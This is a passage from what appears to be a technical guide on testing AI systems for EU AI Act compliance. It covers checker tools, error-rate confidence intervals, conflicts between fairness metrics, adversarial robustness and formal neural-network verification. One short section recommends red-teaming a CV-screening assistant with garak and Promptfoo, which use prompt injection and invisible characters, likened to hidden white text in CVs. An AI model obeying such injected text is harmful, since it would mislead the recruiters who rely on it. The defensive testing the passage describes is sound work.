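| Articles | Subject | Checkers covering them, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Prohibited uses and high-risk classification | 10 each |
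| 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 | Risk management, data, documentation, instructions for use, oversight | 5 each |
| 12 | Logging | 4 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| 27 | Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | 3 |

None of the eight questionnaires covered Article 15, and only one covered any of Articles 9 to 14. This is partly because several of the tools are intended only to classify a system by risk. For a provider of a high-risk system, most of the work comes after classification.

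The tools sometimes misclassified systems. One questionnaire classified a system as prohibited whenever the user ticked "real-time biometric identification", although the Act's ban concerns law enforcement in public places. The user had to deny using the technology to continue. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. These examples don't give an error rate, because Tao and colleagues didn't establish the right legal answer for every output.

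They saw no checker that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from them. A provider can therefore get a wrong result through an honest misunderstanding, or a more favorable one by rewording its answers. The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "if", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text. Some hedging is proper in legal advice, and scientific prose is only a rough comparison. The more useful criticism is that the reports often did not separate doubt about the law from doubt about facts the user could have supplied.

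A provider can most easily mistake a questionnaire for a test when the checker also gives a compliance score, as some do. Suppose the assistant's provider answers yes to 17 of 20 questions and receives a score of 85%. In a file, that score looks like an accuracy of 85%, even though nobody has run a single CV through the assistant. Tao and colleagues warn that such a score can rest entirely on the user's own answers. COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools, instead derives its scores from benchmark results.

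*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, which are safeguards in governance, documentation and procedure, from tests, which examine how a system behaves. A questionnaire can record that a control exists. Of the seven methods the paper lists for robustness and safety, five are tests, such as stress testing and checking whether a model's confidence matches its performance. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls. This seems too lenient, because oversight can also be tested, for example by counting how many planted errors recruiters catch.

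EuConform combines a risk quiz, a source-code scanner and a test that runs on language models installed on the user's own computer. The test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to matching sentences without the stereotype. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the software uses response time instead, which its developer calls an approximation and which presumably also depends on what else the computer is doing. Another command reports whether a file is "valid", meaning only that it follows the published format. The developer states that the tool doesn't replace a conformity assessment, but a hurried reader could easily mistake "valid" for a verdict on the system.

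TERE4AI controls more strictly what its conclusions are based on. A language model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about it, each with a quotation that the software must find in the text (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*). A person can correct these facts before fixed rules determine the risk level. The language model then writes requirements for that system, citing the Act as amended in 2026.

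The researchers tried TERE4AI on an open-source hiring tool and a medical imaging tool, and it generated 250 requirements. Five experts on AI ethics rated a sample of 37, and a majority found every one correct and complete. The experts weren't lawyers, however, and they compared each requirement only with the provisions it cited, so a missing requirement couldn't lower the score. Some requirements came from rules that apply only under certain conditions, and the software doesn't check whether those conditions are met. A second language model, which checks the first, agreed with the experts' majority on correctness in all 37 cases. But the majority judged none of the 37 incorrect, so this agreement doesn't show whether the second model can catch errors.

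TERE4AI never reads a system's code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring tool named program files that no expert opened. TERE4AI's output is a reasonable first draft of what to test, but the provider still has to do the testing.

### Tools for the two example systems

The bank should use Fairlearn to measure the gap in approval rates, because it calculates the measure the bank chose. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. ART suits the tests with deliberately altered applications, if the bank runs it on an isolated machine and loads only its own model files. The bank needs a formal verifier for the rule that a higher income never lowers a score, and the bank's network is small enough to make a proof realistic. AI Verify is worth adding if its explanations or report templates save work. All these tools can run on the bank's own computers, so the bank can test for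 ethnic bias without giving an outside firm access to sensitive records.

The screening assistant's provider should build its tests in Inspect, which doesn't need the model's weights, is under active development, and belongs to a public body that doesn't sell models. For attacks, garak is a sensible choice. QAwerk's *LLM Red Teaming Tools Compared* lists prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the text that a model reads) and invisible characters among garak's methods, and both are close to hiding white text in a CV. garak's developer, NVIDIA, has commercial interests in AI too, so the provider should also run Promptfoo if it has the resources. It should connect every tool to the finished assistant, because the document reader and the provider's own instructions can introduce faults that the rented model doesn't have. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but the provider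 will have to write the most important test items itself, from job descriptions and CVs like those its customers use.

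## Testing a classifier for accuracy, bias and robustness

The network that the bank tested on 10,000 past borrowers was wrong about 22.5% of them. Suppose the bank has since built a better one. It tests the new network on 2,000 past applicants whose repayment history it knows and whose records it held out of training. The network refuses 70 people who repaid and approves 30 who did not, so it misjudges 100 of the 2,000, an error rate of 5%.

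Another 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far off the bank's figure could be through the luck of the draw. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the simplest formula, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the bank, √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) is about 0.0049. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives just under 0.01, so the interval runs from about 4% to 6%.

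The "95%" means that if the bank repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for repeated tuning on the test data. If engineers keep adjusting the network until it does well on these 2,000 people, the records are no longer held out, and the measured error rate will be lower than the true one.

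### Small groups

The 2,000 applicants include 80 self-employed women, and the network misjudges 8 of them. That is 10%, twice the overall rate.

The Wald formula treats the number of errors as if it followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few errors. It can also give impossible answers. In one of Lu's examples, a detector finds 17 of 20 sources, and a corrected version of the formula puts the upper limit on its detection rate at 100.5%. For small samples, Lu recommends exact or Bayesian methods. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the probability of each possible error count directly. For 8 errors in 80, its upper limit is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 8 or fewer errors, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 8 or more. Another option, the Wilson interval, adjusts the bell-curve method, and NIST's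 *Confidence intervals* notes that statisticians have recommended it for almost any sample size.

| Method | 95% interval for 8 errors in 80 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 3.4% to 16.6% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 18.5% |
| Exact | 4.4% to 18.8% |

The exact interval tends to be a little too wide, which is acceptable in a safety file. The bank should choose its method before it sees the results, because the choice changes the upper limit by two points here.

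The exact interval for the true error rate among self-employed women runs from about 4% to 19%. The network misjudges 92 of the other 1,920 applicants, or 4.8%, so it may be as accurate for self-employed women as for everybody else, or it may be wrong almost four times as often. Comparing the two groups directly is also inconclusive, because the interval for the difference of about 5 points runs from roughly −1 to 12, which includes zero.

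That interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but this does not show that the bank treats the two groups equally, because a test on 80 people would miss many real differences. To support a claim of equal treatment, the bank would have to decide before the test on the largest difference it considers negligible, say 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. The bank's interval extends to 12 points, so it does not support the claim. Drug researchers use intervals in this way to show that two products are equivalent.

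Lu also gives a formula for planning the sample, n ≥ z²p(1 − p)/d², where p is the expected rate and d the precision wanted. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within 3 points takes 385 people. Self-employed women make up 4% of the bank's applicants, so a random sample would need about 9,600 people to include that many. Oversampling self-employed women would require far fewer records.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculated how badly an overall audit can mislead. The paper's invented system has to fail less than 5% of the time. It fails in 2% of ordinary cases, but in 15% of cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of its traffic. An audit of 400 random cases would contain about four from the subgroup, and the system would pass 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 would pass it almost every time, because a larger sample only gives a better estimate of the average.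 Certifying the subgroup separately takes 312 of its own cases, or 31,200 cases in total if the auditor samples at random.

Fairness toolkits do little to prevent this mistake. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi et al., 2025) points out that people usually compare a single figure from the toolkit with a fixed threshold, whether the group contains ten people or ten thousand. Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. For example, if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 people before the data show a significant disadvantage.

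For groups like these, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the result as unresolved. In experiments with a planted gap of 15 points, its method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. When more data are unavailable, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its decisions. The bank could check, for instance, whether the network relies heavily on months of unbroken employment, which would disadvantage self-employed people regardless of the measured error rates.

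Testing many subgroups makes false positives more likely. If a bank checks 20 separate groups that it treats alike, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each group, which requires larger samples.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Toolkits report dozens of fairness figures, but most of them are versions of three ideas, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines formally:

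- **Selection rates.** The tester divides one group's approval rate by that of the most-approved group. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.
- **Equal error rates**, or equalised odds. Among people who repaid, the network refuses the same share of each group, and among people who did not, it approves the same share. Equal opportunity, the measure on which the bank's earlier network showed no gap, is the first half of this.
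- **Calibration within groups.** A given score means the same chance of repayment in every group. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 repay, so do 70% of the women.

Suppose that half of the 2,000 applicants are under 30. Of the 1,000 older applicants, 800 repaid, compared with 600 of the 1,000 younger ones. In both groups, the network refuses 5% of the people who repaid and approves 5% of those who did not.

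| | Older | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid and approved | 760 | 570 |
| Repaid but refused | 40 | 30 |
| Did not repay but approved | 10 | 20 |
| Did not repay and refused | 190 | 380 |
| Approval rate | 77% | 59% |
| Share of approved applicants who repaid | 98.7% | 96.6% |

The error rates are identical, but the ratio of approval rates is 59/77, or 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. To pass, the bank would have to approve at least 26 more of the younger applicants. Approving more who repaid would lower the younger group's rate of wrongful refusals below 5%, and approving more who did not would raise its rate of wrongful approvals above 5%, so the error rates would no longer match. Refusing more of the older applicants would also make the error rates differ.

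Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Let b be the share of a group that repays, T the share of repayers whom the network approves, and F the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then bT + (1 − b)F. If T and F are the same for two groups, their approval rates differ by

(b₁ − b₂)(T − F)

which in this case is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often, or if T equals F, meaning that the network approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result. In their invented mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A classifier that preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group satisfies both measures, but the bank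 might as well draw lots.

Equal error rates also conflict with the idea behind calibration. In the table, an approval is a slightly better sign of repayment for an older applicant than for a younger one. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that, except under narrow conditions, several of these measures can't all hold when groups differ in their underlying rates, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. The best-known real case is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its designers made its predictions equally reliable across groups, but a later study found that it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

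### Why the toolkit cannot choose

As with men and women, the bank's choice among these measures should depend on why one group repaid less often. The younger applicants may simply have had less money, or earlier lenders may have charged them higher interest for no good reason and caused some of them to default. The 2,000 records fit both explanations, so no toolkit can use them to distinguish between the two.

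The AI Act requires providers to deal with bias but names no metric, an omission that *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticizes. Sometimes the available data determine which metric can be used. In lending, comparing error rates requires knowing who would have repaid. Selection rates can be calculated without that information, which is one reason legal frameworks often rely on them. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether the groups' underlying rates differ before relying on selection rates.

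Whoever merges several fairness metrics into a single score still has to decide how much each one counts, and the single score makes that decision harder for an outsider to see. India's fairness standard, for example, uses a "Fairness Score" that, according to Agarwal and Nene, aggregates several metrics.

The four-fifths rule sounds precise but can be applied in different ways. Ferrara and colleagues express it as a maximum difference of 0.2 in selection rates, instead of a minimum ratio of 0.8. The bank's selection rates differ by 18 percentage points, which meets the difference limit, but their ratio of 0.77 is below the minimum. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.72 to 0.82, which includes 0.8, so the sample does not clearly show a failure.

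Results this close to a limit can also change with the way the computer does the calculations. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) varied only this, keeping the models, records and thresholds fixed. For models like the bank's, including small neural networks tested on Californian mortgage applications, switching the arithmetic changed a few individual decisions but none of the 144 audit verdicts checked. Compression had larger effects. In a compressed 8-bit format, a language model with 24 billion parameters selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its gap in selection rates between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the study's limit of 5. At the original thresholds, pass-or-fail verdicts changed only where the sampling interval already included the limit. The bank should therefore run its fairness tests on the same set-up that will process real applications,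 and treat a narrow pass as undecided.

### Noise, shifted data and attacks

So far the bank has tested its network on clean records. Robustness tests show how it performs when the inputs are disturbed, and it makes sense to run them in order of difficulty.

**Random noise.** The bank first decides which disturbances are realistic, such as a debt figure that is wrong by 2%, a rounded income or an empty field. It then makes perhaps 100 disturbed copies of each application and counts how often the decision changes. This needs no repayment records, because the bank compares the network's decisions on the copies with its decision on the original. If the decision changes in 0.5% of copies, every applicant may face a tiny risk, or a handful near the cut-off may have a decision that changes in about half their copies. The bank should therefore also report how many applicants had at least one change.

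**Shifted data.** The people who apply for loans change over time, which the noise test doesn't capture. The bank can test for this by training the network on older loans and testing it on newer ones, or by testing it on a region left out of training. It should look especially for loans from a recession. Unlike the noise test, this one needs real outcomes, so the bank has to wait until the newer loans have run long enough. Buscemi and colleagues also list drift detection, which means monitoring whether incoming data have moved away from the data used in development. Drift detection gives an earlier warning, though a change in the data doesn't always make the network less accurate.

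In an adversarial search, the tester looks for the most damaging change to the inputs within set limits. For example, an applicant might score 0.47, just below a cut-off of 0.50. The software uses the network's weights to calculate which way to move each input to raise the score fastest. It moves the inputs a small step that way, brings any that have passed their limits back within them, and repeats. If the tester has no access to the weights, the software can try changes and keep those that raise the score.

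A simple calculation shows why testing with random noise cannot replace testing with attacks. Suppose that all twenty inputs affect the score equally, by an amount w per unit, and that each can move by up to ε. An attack moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by 20wε. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their total effect has a standard deviation of wε√(20/3), or about 2.6wε. The attack's effect is almost eight times this standard deviation, so random noise would practically never match it, and a network can pass millions of noise trials but fail the first attack.

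If the attack finds nothing, the bank has learned only that this attack failed with these settings. The search may have stopped too early or got stuck in a region where small steps don't change the score. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers dozens of attacks, and each depends on settings such as how far the inputs may move, how many steps to take and how often to restart from a new point. If the tester leaves a setting blank, the software uses a default that its developers chose without knowing the bank's data. A limit of 0.3, for example, allows a large change to a pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, but only a thirty-cent change to an income in euros. An attack under that limit will almost certainly fail, and the report will make the network look robust.

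The bank can check that its attack works by raising the limits on input changes until the attack succeeds. If the attack still can't turn a refusal into an approval when every input may take any value, the search is broken. The bank also has to write its own rules about which inputs can change, because software built for images may alter both a credit card that an applicant could close before applying and a missed payment that the applicant can't undo. In its file, the bank should name the attack, the version and all the settings, and claim only that this search found no harmful change. To rule out every harmful change within the limits, it needs a formal proof.

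### How many trials without a failure?

An error rate of 5% may be tolerable for lending decisions, but the bank will want some faults to be much rarer. Suppose it wants to claim that rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred euros changes fewer than 1 decision in 1,000. A short calculation gives the number of applications it must test, without seeing any changes, to support that claim.

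If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants this to be at most 5%, so that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely get through by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995, or about 3,000 trials. When p is small, n ≈ 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

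| Claimed failure rate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below one in a billion | About 3 billion |

The formula can also be used to find the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bank's 2,000 held-out applicants can therefore show, at best, that the failure rate is below about 0.15%, and further analysis of the same data cannot lower that limit to 0.1%.

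A system can fail once and still pass, but the bank must plan for this before testing begins. A test that allows a single failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1% claim. The bank can't restart the count after a failure, because a system given enough attempts will eventually pass by luck. deVadoss simulated series of 24 certifications in which some of the systems were exactly at the failure limit. Repeating the same test each time, at a nominal error level of 5%, wrongly certified at least one system in 23% of the series.

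All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the cases come from the population in which people will use the system. Both assumptions are easy to break. If the bank takes 30 applications and rounds each income in 100 different ways, it has 3,000 results but probably not much more information than 30 applicants provide. The second assumption is harder for the bank to meet, because it has complete records only for people who got loans.

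A provider may also benefit from describing its users favourably. In another of deVadoss's simulations, each provider declared what mix of cases its system would face, and the auditor drew the test cases from that mix. By overstating the share of easy cases, providers raised their average chance of certification from 2.3% to 48% without changing their systems. deVadoss proposes a financial penalty that increases with the difference between the declared mix and actual traffic, but this requires someone to be able to observe the traffic.

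### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing certification on this kind of testing. It argues that governments demand safe AI without stating how often a system may fail or how to check. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

Levy and Perl split certification into two stages. In the first, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. They insist that this is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and that engineers should not make it alone. In the second stage, the developer estimates an upper limit on the actual failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

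The second stage relies on two existing methods. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced a way to estimate the chance that a random disturbance makes a network misclassify an input. It works like this:

1. The software creates many randomly disturbed copies of one input, all within the permitted range.
2. It runs them through the network and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
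3. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, and if not, tries to transform them so that they do.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer's confidence will cross a set level.

The second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random selection of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Both methods need only the network's outputs, so an outside tester can use them without seeing the weights.

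The accuracy figures that Levy and Perl cite come from earlier experiments. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and exceeded a 24-hour limit on slightly larger networks. In tests on text with random typing errors, RoMA's estimates were accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Levy and Perl's own case study, of an automatic emergency braking system, describes how certification would proceed but contains no measured results.

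An error of 1% is very good for many purposes, but it is little help in judging a failure rate of one in a billion, the target in the braking example. RoMA can estimate such rates from a modest sample only by extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. A curve can match a few thousand values well and still be badly wrong about events that rare.

The margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. For values that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2t²) samples for a margin of t at 99% confidence. With t at one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The failure-free formula would require 4.6 billion trials at the same confidence. *gRoMA* (2023) reduces the requirement by assuming that the values stay within five standard deviations of their average, which again depends on the normal distribution. Its evaluation uses 100 images per category and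 a tolerance of 5%, which is fifty million times the target for the brakes. The method looks much more useful for failure rates of around 1% than for the rates required in aviation.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. If the confidence values don't follow a normal distribution even after the transformation, the method gives no formal guarantee. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified. The certificate is no longer valid if real conditions move outside the tested range, and it doesn't cover fairness or deliberate attacks.

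The order of the two stages is probably the most useful part of the proposal for the bank, since Article 9 already requires it to set thresholds before testing. However, no authority has set an acceptable failure rate for credit scoring, so the bank would have to carry out the first stage itself. Because it has its network's weights, it can also try to prove robustness instead of estimating it. The screening assistant's provider has no weights and would gain more from a method that needs only outputs. But language models' confidence values often fail the test for a normal distribution when the disturbances are typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest substituting words of similar meaning instead, which usually keeps the distribution normal, but the certificate then doesn't cover typing errors.

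## Proving properties of a neural network with formal verifiers

To use a formal verifier, the bank supplies the network f, a region X and a condition ψ on the output, and the verifier tries to prove that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that verifiers look for an x in X that breaks the condition. If they can show that none exists, they have proved the property. The tools print "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample.

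Researchers mostly study local robustness, where X is a small box around one known input and the condition is that the classification stays the same. The bank could check whether its decision on a particular applicant would stay the same if each figure were off by up to 2%. Proving its rule that a higher income never lowers a score is more ambitious, because X then covers every applicant within the bank's limits.

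### A proof small enough to do by hand

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This network has one input and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying x = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives y = 1, 0 and 1. All three outputs are within the limit, but they cover only three of infinitely many inputs.

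The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. Here 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this neither proves nor refutes the claim. The bound is loose because the first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both depending on the same x.

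Splitting the region at x = 0.5 fixes this. For x from 0 to 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. The two halves cover the whole region and y is at most 1 in both, so the claim is true.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can often avoid splitting by keeping track of x. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output always lies on or below the straight line through the two end points:

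ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Both neurons in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 for z gives ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x, and substituting 1 − 2x gives ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ 1 − x. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which proves the claim without any split.

A method called CROWN bounds the output of a deep network. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it above and below, until the output lies between two linear functions of the original inputs. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

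The advantage over intervals grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier across two graphics processors and used intervals for some of the calculations inside the network to reduce communication between the processors. This moved the final bounds by between 2.5 and 5.6 with four layers of 256 neurons, and by about 750 or more with six layers. The bounds were still correct, but bounds as loose as those for six layers would rarely be enough to prove a property.

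Lower bounds leave more choice, because every line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons in the example, the bound is y ≥ 2x − 1, which allows y to be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the slopes to get the tightest bound, much as engineers train a network.

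### Branch and bound

Even well-chosen lines leave some slack. At z = 0, the line (z + 1)/2 allows an output of 0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. In a network with thousands of neurons, this can add up to a useless bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN then splits the problem on one neuron:

1. It considers separately the inputs for which z is at least 0, where ReLU(z) is just z, and those for which z is negative, where ReLU(z) is 0. The neuron is now exactly linear in both cases, so its slack disappears.
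2. It computes new bounds for each case and sets aside the cases it can prove.
3. It splits the remaining cases on further neurons, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The split at x = 0.5 in the small example was of this kind, because 2x − 1 changes sign there. The β in the name refers to extra multipliers that bring each case's condition, such as z ≥ 0, into the calculation of the bounds. These multipliers let a graphics processor handle thousands of cases in parallel, whereas the tool would otherwise have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case.

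Intervals and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. They never confirm a false property (if the software has no bugs), but they may return "unknown". Branch and bound is complete, meaning it always reaches a definite answer with enough time.

A proof can take a very long time. If the signs of k neurons can vary within the region, the verifier may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. A larger region usually lets more signs vary, so a proof that takes seconds for errors of 1% may not finish for errors of 5%.

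No known method avoids this problem in general. The developers of Reluplex, an early verifier, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause, plus a few that rule out values between 0 and 1, has a total output of 0 only if every clause holds. A method that could always determine quickly whether a network's output can reach 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in the class known as NP. For this reason, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness but keep soundness.

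Memory is another limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the weights of a single wide layer took up about 4 GB, and the verifier needed almost 27 GB to check the network. Using two processors halved the load on each.

### What the 2026 competition shows

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition that provides the best public evidence on what verifiers can do. The organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. Networks come in a common file format, ONNX, and properties in a language, VNN-LIB. A provider that exports its network to ONNX can therefore try several of the competing tools without rewriting everything.

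In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools in the competition. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores proportional to their points.

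| Place | Tool | Score, of 2,400 | Tasks solved, of 3,373 | Commercial or closed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | Gurobi, an optimisation program, for some tasks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | The tool itself is closed source |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | MATLAB |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | None |

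α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, placed NeuralSAT and PyRAT behind it that year. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

A provider will probably get somewhat worse results on its own network. Each team chooses the settings for its tool, the teams vote on which benchmarks count, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, which could matter more to the bank than a few places in the ranking. SuperSimple, which uses only basic methods, solved 46% of the tasks. It runs a quick attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching.

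The benchmarks cover image classifiers, image generators, object detectors, malware detectors and controllers for aircraft and power grids. The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | Small sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
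| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The tool solved every task on the largest network in the table, even though that network has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some of those tasks allow only one pixel to change. The input region and the operations inside the network affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of parameters does.

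The way a network is written can affect how well a tool verifies it. The Relusplitter benchmark converts existing networks into new ones that compute exactly the same function but have more neurons whose signs can vary. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its tasks, but PyRAT solved only 78%.

### Checking the bank's income rule

The bank's rule compares two applicants, so the verifier has to consider two runs of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express this directly, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. The bank can think of the two runs as one larger network that takes an applicant's data x and an increase in income d, and returns the difference between the two scores:

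g(x, d) = f(x with income raised by d) − f(x)

The property is then g(x, d) ≥ 0 for every x and d in the region. Intervals are almost useless here. If they show only that each score lies between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Linear bounds work better because both scores depend on the same x, and much of that dependence cancels. When d = 0 the difference is zero, so any looseness in the lower bound there makes the proof fail. The bank could sensibly allow a small tolerance and prove that a raise never lowers the score by more than, say, 0.001.

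The bank's first verification attempt may produce a counterexample. The 2026 competition included 50 tasks about this type of rule on aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Those networks had a different purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often credit-scoring networks break the rule, but ordinary training does not enforce it. A counterexample would still be useful to the bank because it consists of two specific applicant profiles, which staff can run through the network to see the fault.

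### From aircraft networks to image classifiers

The best-known benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 verification tasks.

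When researchers first attempted these tasks, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

ACAS Xu has 300 neurons but only five inputs, which makes it easier to verify than one would expect from its size. A verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but would give more than a million for the credit scorer, which has twenty inputs. The bank will therefore depend more on splitting on neurons, which may well work because its network is small.

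Image classifiers are much harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six of them with methods designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and those alone used about 35 days of computing time.

Two of the networks sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each pixel value can change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, which people would hardly notice.

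| Network | Correct on the original images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

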